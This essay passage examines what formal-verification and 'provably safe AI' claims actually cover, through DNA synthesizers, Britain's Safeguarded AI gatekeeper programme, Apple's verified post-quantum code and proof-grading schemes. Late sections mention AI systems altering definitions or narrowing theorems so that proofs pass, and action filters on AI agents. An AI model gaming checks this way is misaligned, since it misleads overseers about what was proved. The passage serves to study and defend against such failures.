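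Advocates also argue that an AI can be dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that such plans require a world predictable enough to model accurately. This inference seems hasty, because the AI's predictions may come from a network that nobody can audit. An attacker also needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, whereas the defenders' model has to be right about every plan they approve.

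Advocates' best reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes these explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. In making this reply, advocates concede that the assumptions may be wrong. It is a good argument for writing world models, but it does not support the claim that a proof makes harm impossible.

Specifications can fail even when they are short. Tegmark and Omohundro call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a thief with a stolen password would meet that specification. They also cite a report that for 15 years the code to prevent unauthorised launches of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A proof that no missile could launch without the right code might have been valid even though the code was easy to guess.

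### A DNA synthesizer that refuses dangerous orders

Both proposals include machines that make DNA to order but refuse to make anything dangerous. An order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, so this looks like a good subject for proof. A simple specification would be

made(s) ⇒ for every sequence b on the list L, d(s, b) > k,

where s is an order, L is a list of dangerous sequences, d measures how different two sequences are and k is a chosen limit. In other words, the machine makes nothing that is too similar to a listed sequence. Proving this about the machine's software should be well within reach of current tools.

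A synthesizer that refuses every order also satisfies this specification, like the pump that never delivers any painkiller. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require their version to accept sequences that could benefit people. Even a specification based on a list would have to settle several other matters:

- *The product.* The software checks letters, but the machine makes molecules. Somebody has to model the chemistry and its errors.
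- *The list.* Somebody has to decide what goes on it and who may change it, and the machine has to recognise a genuine update.
- *The comparison.* If d and k are too lenient, slightly altered dangerous sequences pass. If they are too strict, the machine refuses harmless relatives.
- *Separate orders.* Pieces that are harmless alone may not be harmless together, so the rule may have to cover earlier orders and other companies' machines.
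- *Exceptions.* A vaccine laboratory may have good reasons to order part of a dangerous virus.
- *The attacker.* The proof has to state whether the attacker can only submit orders or can also open the case and replace parts.

The theorem would still not cover a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious example addresses this with a world model of "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology". The AI has to verify that each sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. This would need a definition of harm, an account of every route from a piece of DNA to an illness, and a limit that reflects the number of orders. If each order may carry a one-in-a-million risk, a million orders could lead to one harmful use on average.

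Dickson directed his argument about simulating whole human bodies at this ambitious version. One of his critics called this unfair, since advocates had also proposed synthesizers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. Each is right, but about a different specification. Engineers could probably prove that a machine refuses to make anything too similar to an item on a list, which would be valuable because it would stop people from using that machine to make many known dangers. Nobody currently knows how to prove that a machine refuses to make anything harmful, and a reader told only that a machine is "provably safe" could not tell which of the two claims was meant.

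### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt described here to test these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, directed it at first. Work began in mid-2024. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should use powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

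ARIA has since given up one strand of that plan, which was to fund machine-learning research to produce a general-purpose version of the gatekeeper system. In an interview dated 28 November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped choosing a team for this strand because it now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon anyway. Leadership passed to Nora Ammann, who had helped coordinate the 2024 paper. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications strand would also concentrate on cybersecurity.

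Ammann set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The programme has moved the £18 million intended for machine learning into open-source tools that help AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann says the plan changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping people build secure software, hardware and infrastructure. It will end in late 2027.

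The change of plan counts against the claim that everyone will use equipment that demands proofs, since the programme set up to build that consensus no longer expects it in time. It doesn't show that world models are impossible, and Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to power grids, transport and medical devices. Ammann also describes more modest goals than the phrase "provably safe" suggests. For models of the climate or of epidemics, the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency", which is close to Brian Cantwell Smith's 1985 proposal to speak of "relative consistency".

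*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, an example of the work the programme now supports. In this collaboration with Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, researchers want to verify the software that runs language models for many customers at once. A fault in that software could shut down a service that businesses and governments rely on, or expose one customer's data to another. Unlike most large software projects, Keystone has a clear specification to work from, because a language model calculates each next token (a word or part of a word) by a definite mathematical function.

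Others also treat infrastructure as the promising target. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, ranks formal verification ninth in importance. It recommends the method for AI systems and the infrastructure around them, but accepts that formal verification can secure only what people can formally define.

### What cheap proofs have changed

When the two proposals appeared, the effort of writing proofs was a serious objection to both. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify code at the scale they needed, but guessed that automated proving would soon be transformed. In 2024 Omohundro passed on predictions that AI would prove theorems at PhD level by 2026. The optimists were right, as AI systems have since written the proofs about 123 libraries and Signal's encryption described earlier.

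Small teams benefit too. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person working with a group of AI agents verified a system from its applications down to its chip in five weeks. The author is a specialist in formal methods and doesn't claim that others could do the same. Even so, the paper concludes that verification now speeds up AI-assisted programming instead of adding work, which would have seemed strange a few years ago. People also used to have to redo much of a proof whenever the requirements changed, and AI reduces that work.

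These results answer the doubt about effort for ordinary software with a clear specification, but not yet for large neural networks, since the best verifiers still fail on many questions about tiny ones. Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. A possible alternative is a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. For a ball in a bowl, the certificate could be its energy. If the energy falls at every moment until the ball reaches the bottom, the ball must settle there, so nobody has to calculate its path. Researchers can train a second neural network to find a similar quantity for a complicated machine, then check that the quantity does fall. This could make proofs about controllers easier, but they would still depend on the model of the machine.

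Doubts about specifications remain largely unanswered, and they become more pressing as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann writes that as proofs multiply, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviews 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks. Like Shashank's hardware study, it finds that when language models translate English rules into logic, the results are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning. Mike Dodds of Galois put the problem more bluntly when he titled a June 2025 essay *Specifications Don't Exist*.

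The survey also describes a difficulty with checking actions one at a time, which is the most mature method and the only one in the survey shown working in real products. In one study it covers, a filter stopped most of the agents' unsafe actions, but the agents still didn't reliably complete their tasks safely. This could happen if, for instance, a filter let an agent cancel a customer's order but blocked the refund. Each decision might follow its rule, but the customer would lose the money. To prevent this, somebody has to specify what a safe outcome is for the whole task.

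AI can help with specifications too. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to propose them, criticise them and find cases where two versions disagree, much as TiCoder does for small programs. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with help from AI. But AI can't discover from mathematics alone how much risk people will accept or how a new virus will affect their bodies. The first requires asking people, and the second requires studying biology. Even Keystone's clear specification covers only whether the software runs the language model correctly, so software that meets it will still deliver any harmful answer the model calculates.

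## What should a careful reader ask of such a claim?

Regehr (2026) wrote that the core problem with formal verification is working out what somebody proved and whether it is relevant to what you care about. One person who replied mentioned EverCrypt, a cryptographic library whose developers had proved that it never uses memory after freeing it. A program that never frees any memory would also satisfy that property, even though it could run out of memory.

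Readers don't have to follow a proof to find out what it covers. They can put seven questions to whoever makes the claim.

1. *What exactly did they prove, and about which version?* A proof supports only the property it names, and the next release may not have that property. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) gives a good answer. It limits its result to "functional correctness against the supplied contracts", meaning the specifications of individual functions, and lists what this leaves out, including whether those contracts are adequate. "Our library is formally verified" is evasive.
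2. *Is the proof about the design, the source code or the program that runs?* Errors can creep in between one and the next. The developers of mlkem-native, an open-source implementation of ML-KEM, answer for each language separately. Their proofs about C concern the source code, while those about assembly concern the bytes that the processor executes. They also warn that a different assembler may produce different bytes. "We verified the protocol" may mean that nobody has proved anything about the software.
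3. *Which inputs and surroundings does it cover?* Attackers look for the cases that the makers left out. "Inputs under 64 megabytes" is a good answer, as is mlkem-native's statement that its C proofs run only on 64-bit systems. "All conditions" is evasive, because every model omits something.
4. *Who wrote the specification, and who reviewed it?* A proof can't show that the specification is what people wanted. The best answers name a public standard and a reviewer who didn't write the code, and identify any part that an AI system wrote. "Our experts wrote it" leaves open whether anybody else has read it.
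5. *What does the proof assume, and what else has to work?* The guarantee may fail if any of these things does. A good answer is a list like seL4's, which includes items that are awkward for its makers. "Standard assumptions" is evasive unless the list is a click away.
6. *Who can rerun the proof, and does anybody do so when the code changes?* Verified code may lose its guarantees when somebody modifies it, as Bhargavan points out. Good answers include public proof files, the exact versions of the tools and a record of automatic runs. "Independent experts confirmed it" is weak if nobody else can repeat what they did.
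7. *Which harms or attacks are outside?* The one that worries the reader may be among them. According to mlkem-native's developers, their proofs don't address Spectre, measurements of power use or deliberate tampering with the hardware. "No system is perfect" sounds modest but is just as evasive as "unhackable", since it is true of everything.

### Apple's quantum-secure code

On 22 May 2026 Apple released source code for corecrypto, the cryptographic library in its operating systems, along with proofs about its ML-KEM and ML-DSA code. The announcement explains the method in some detail.

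Apple's engineers translated their C code by hand into Cryptol, a language for describing cryptographic algorithms, and used a tool called SAW to verify that the translation matches the code. A program built by the company Galois then converted the Cryptol into Isabelle. The engineers also translated the two US standards, FIPS 203 for ML-KEM and FIPS 204 for ML-DSA, into Isabelle by hand. They proved in more than 50,000 steps that the code and the standards agree. For speed, Apple had replaced some C subroutines with hand-written assembly for ARM64 processors, so the engineers proved each replacement equivalent to the C version.

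A mistake in translating the C code would make SAW's check fail. A mistake in translating the standards would usually make the final proof fail, unless the programmers had misread the standard in the same way.

One of Apple's examples shows why it matters whether a proof covers the whole algorithm or only its parts. A subroutine adds two lists of 16-bit numbers, which run from −32,768 to 32,767. If it adds 30,000 and 10,000, the result wraps round to −25,536. The addition in the Isabelle specification wraps round too, so the subroutine is correct by that specification. But ML-KEM's arithmetic depends on remainders after division by 3,329. The remainder should be 52, but after wrapping it is 1,096. A proof of the whole algorithm therefore has to show that such large numbers never reach this subroutine.

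Apple required its proofs to cover the full sequence of subroutines as well as each one separately. The work revealed a missing step in an early version of the ML-DSA code, which in rare cases could have allowed numbers to go out of range and led to wrong output. Apple says conventional testing would not have caught it. The engineers also found an error in someone else's proof and fixed it for the specific values their code uses.

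| Question | Apple's answer in the post | Not in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Property and version | The code computes what FIPS 203 and 204 prescribe; release of 22 May 2026 | Which of the standards' parameter sets (key sizes) it covers; which iOS and macOS versions contain this code |
| Design, source or running program | C source code and ARM64 assembly | Any check of the compiled C code on devices |
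| Inputs and surroundings | Both algorithms in full, except that SAW can't cover every ML-DSA message size | Which message sizes it does cover |
| Specification | The US standards, translated by hand | Who reviewed the translation |
| Assumptions | The compiler works correctly | A full list, including the models of C and the processor |
| Rerunning | Proofs and tools are public, some under a restricted licence | Whether Apple reruns the proofs after every change; whether any outsider has |
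| Outside | Information leaks, which Apple addresses with testing and coding rules | A list of attacks; whether random number generation is covered |

Apple also published a longer technical paper that discusses the method's limitations, so it may contain some of the missing answers. Outsiders can examine the public code, which has a dedicated folder for formal verification, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares iPhone and Mac post-quantum cryptography code on GitHub* (2026). Galois' *Announcing Isabelle support for SAW* presents the translator as a new feature that other SAW users can try.

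The strongest sentence this evidence supports is something like:

*Apple has machine-checked proofs that the C source code and ARM64 assembly for ML-KEM and ML-DSA in its corecrypto release of 22 May 2026 compute what Apple's formal translation of FIPS 203 and FIPS 204 prescribes, except for some ML-DSA message sizes, provided that the proof tools and their models of C and the processor are right.*

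To extend this to a phone, one must also assume that the compiler is correct and that the phone runs this version. The sentence is too long for a headline, but "Apple proves its quantum-secure code follows US standards" would fit and at least name the property. Reinhardt's *Apple shipped formal proofs for its post-quantum crypto* instead adds "2.5 billion devices now run verified code" to its headline. Apple gave that figure for all devices that use corecrypto. It didn't say how many run the May release, and the proofs about C don't cover the compiled code that the devices run.

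Apple itself was more careful in places. AppleMagazine's *Apple Quantum Security Opens Its Code to Review* reports that the company calls its proofs "strong evidence" and notes that formal verification alone doesn't guarantee correctness or security. Apple also combines the new algorithms with older ones, an approach it calls hybrid cryptography. It has had years to harden the older algorithms' code against side-channel attacks, so the combination protects users from some of the dangers the proofs don't cover.

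Apple's code and mlkem-native are both formally verified implementations of ML-KEM, but their developers have proved different things. Apple has proved that its C code gives the right answers. mlkem-native's developers have not, but they have proved that their C code is free of memory errors and integer overflows. They have also proved that their assembly code doesn't branch or choose memory addresses based on secret data, a common cause of timing leaks. Apple relies on coding rules and tests for that. A buyer worried about wrong answers might reasonably choose differently from one worried about timing leaks, but the label "formally verified ML-KEM" wouldn't help either of them choose.

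### What the common phrases leave open

| Phrase | Question |
|---|---|
| Verified | By proof, by testing or in some other way, and against what? |
| Proven secure | Against an attacker who can do what? |
| Provably safe | Which harm does the proof rule out, and in what model of the world? |
| Certified | By whom, to which standard and level, and for which version? |
| Mathematically guaranteed | If which assumptions hold, and with what probability? |

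A careful reader should ask what a product's certificate covers, separately from what its proof covers. Apple's security policy for version 12.0 of its corecrypto module under FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic products, is for Security Level 1, the lowest of four, which doesn't require any formal proof. A seller could truthfully call a product both certified and formally verified even if the certificate and the proof concern different versions and different properties.

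### Would better labels help?

Keles's proposal would change how people phrase their claims. Others would change what makers publish, or have somebody check it.

Kobeissi favours disclosure. As Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises the proposals in *Verification Theatre*, projects should publish a machine-readable list of the modules, properties and processors for which they have complete proofs. They should run the full verification after every change, flag slow proofs instead of skipping them, and state limitations as prominently as strengths. The paper also describes a review that outsiders can do with ordinary text-searching tools:

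1. Find the code that the proofs exclude and any settings that accept modules without proof.
2. Compare the specification with the published standard, especially its constants and limits.
3. Confirm that the proof tools really check the proofs.
4. Compare the results with what the makers tell the public.

According to Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), libcrux's status page had "yes" in all three columns for a module with an unchecked proof. A list generated automatically from the build settings would have shown "no" and exposed the error. A list typed by hand can be wrong in the same way as the status page.

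Even an accurate list won't reveal that a complete proof is about the wrong thing. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes verification that developers do carry out but that "covers less than it appears to cover". Disclosing a gap also doesn't prevent mistakes there. In mlkem-native, one tool proves that if the inputs to an assembly routine have absolute values no larger than 8,191, the outputs have absolute values no larger than 23,594. The tool that checks the surrounding C code assumes matching limits, "below 8,192" and "below 23,595", which people copied by hand. The limits agree, and comments in the code warn developers to keep them consistent, but automatic checks wouldn't catch every mismatch.

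*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) grades Lean proofs partly on whether they address the right claim. Each theorem gets two scores from 0 to 4. The *technical level* measures how complete the proof is. A theorem with a placeholder instead of a proof gets 1, one that depends on unfinished parts gets 2, and one with a complete proof from Lean's standard axioms gets 3. Level 4 requires that the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, review and accept the work. The *credited level* can be lower, because it also depends on whether a person finds that the formal statement matches the original claim.

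Take the claim that √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for all non-negative numbers a and b. Suppose an AI system adds the condition that both numbers are at least 1 and completely proves this narrower version. The theorem gets a technical level of 3 but a credited level of 0, because it doesn't establish the original claim.

Mickus and Petkevičius tried the scheme on a campaign to prove that computers can multiply large numbers in fewer than about n log n steps. The campaign's website marked 5 of its 10 goals as proved. The two researchers judged that 3 of these were proofs of the full claim and the other 2 covered only special cases. They also had an AI model work on an unproved goal. It produced 21 valid theorems, but none was a step the goal still needed. In one error during the work, Lean treated the 1/7 in 12^(1/7) as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression came out as 1.

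Two scores are much more informative than "proved", but the credited level is only as reliable as the person who awards it. A single auditor made all the study's comparisons, so nobody knows how often two auditors would agree. The scheme would probably also have given full credit to Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124, since the Lean statement matched the published one. The scheme was designed for mathematics, and none of its levels depends on a compiler, a processor or an attacker, so a theorem about a program could score 3 on both scales even if the program leaked its keys.

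Lean's *comparator* automates some of the comparison by checking that a theorem and the definitions it uses match a trusted reference statement. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, that is about 17.4 million lines long. Instead of reading it all, Lean's developers and others in its community used comparator and a similar tool, con-leche, to confirm that the theorem was the one already stated in Mathlib. They also ran independent checkers on the whole proof.

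This protects very well against an AI system that alters a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Without it, people have to watch for such changes themselves. One contributor to the discussion of *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* writes the main statements with as little AI help as possible, and searches AI-written files for custom code that could change how Lean interprets them. But comparator needs a trusted statement. Mathematicians had one for the Riemann hypothesis, but a company that commissions new payroll software doesn't. If the trusted statement is wrong, comparator will still confirm that the theorem matches it. Independent checkers address a different danger, and they can share a bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed.

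Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, relies on outside evaluators instead. At its highest level, EAL7, makers must write a formal security policy, a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design, and prove that they correspond. They must also show how the design maps to all of the source code, but they don't have to prove that the code implements it. seL4's proofs go further than EAL7 requires in this respect.

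EAL7 does prevent several of the evasive answers. The certificate applies to a named version in a particular configuration, and a document called the *security target* sets out the threats and assumptions. The evaluators also test the product and try to break into it. But the level measures only how thoroughly they checked the maker's claims, so a product can reach a high level even if an assumption in its security target excludes the attack a buyer fears most. The certificate doesn't automatically carry over to the next version. For a library that changes every week, an automatically generated list of current proofs would probably help users more than an EAL7 certificate for last year's code.
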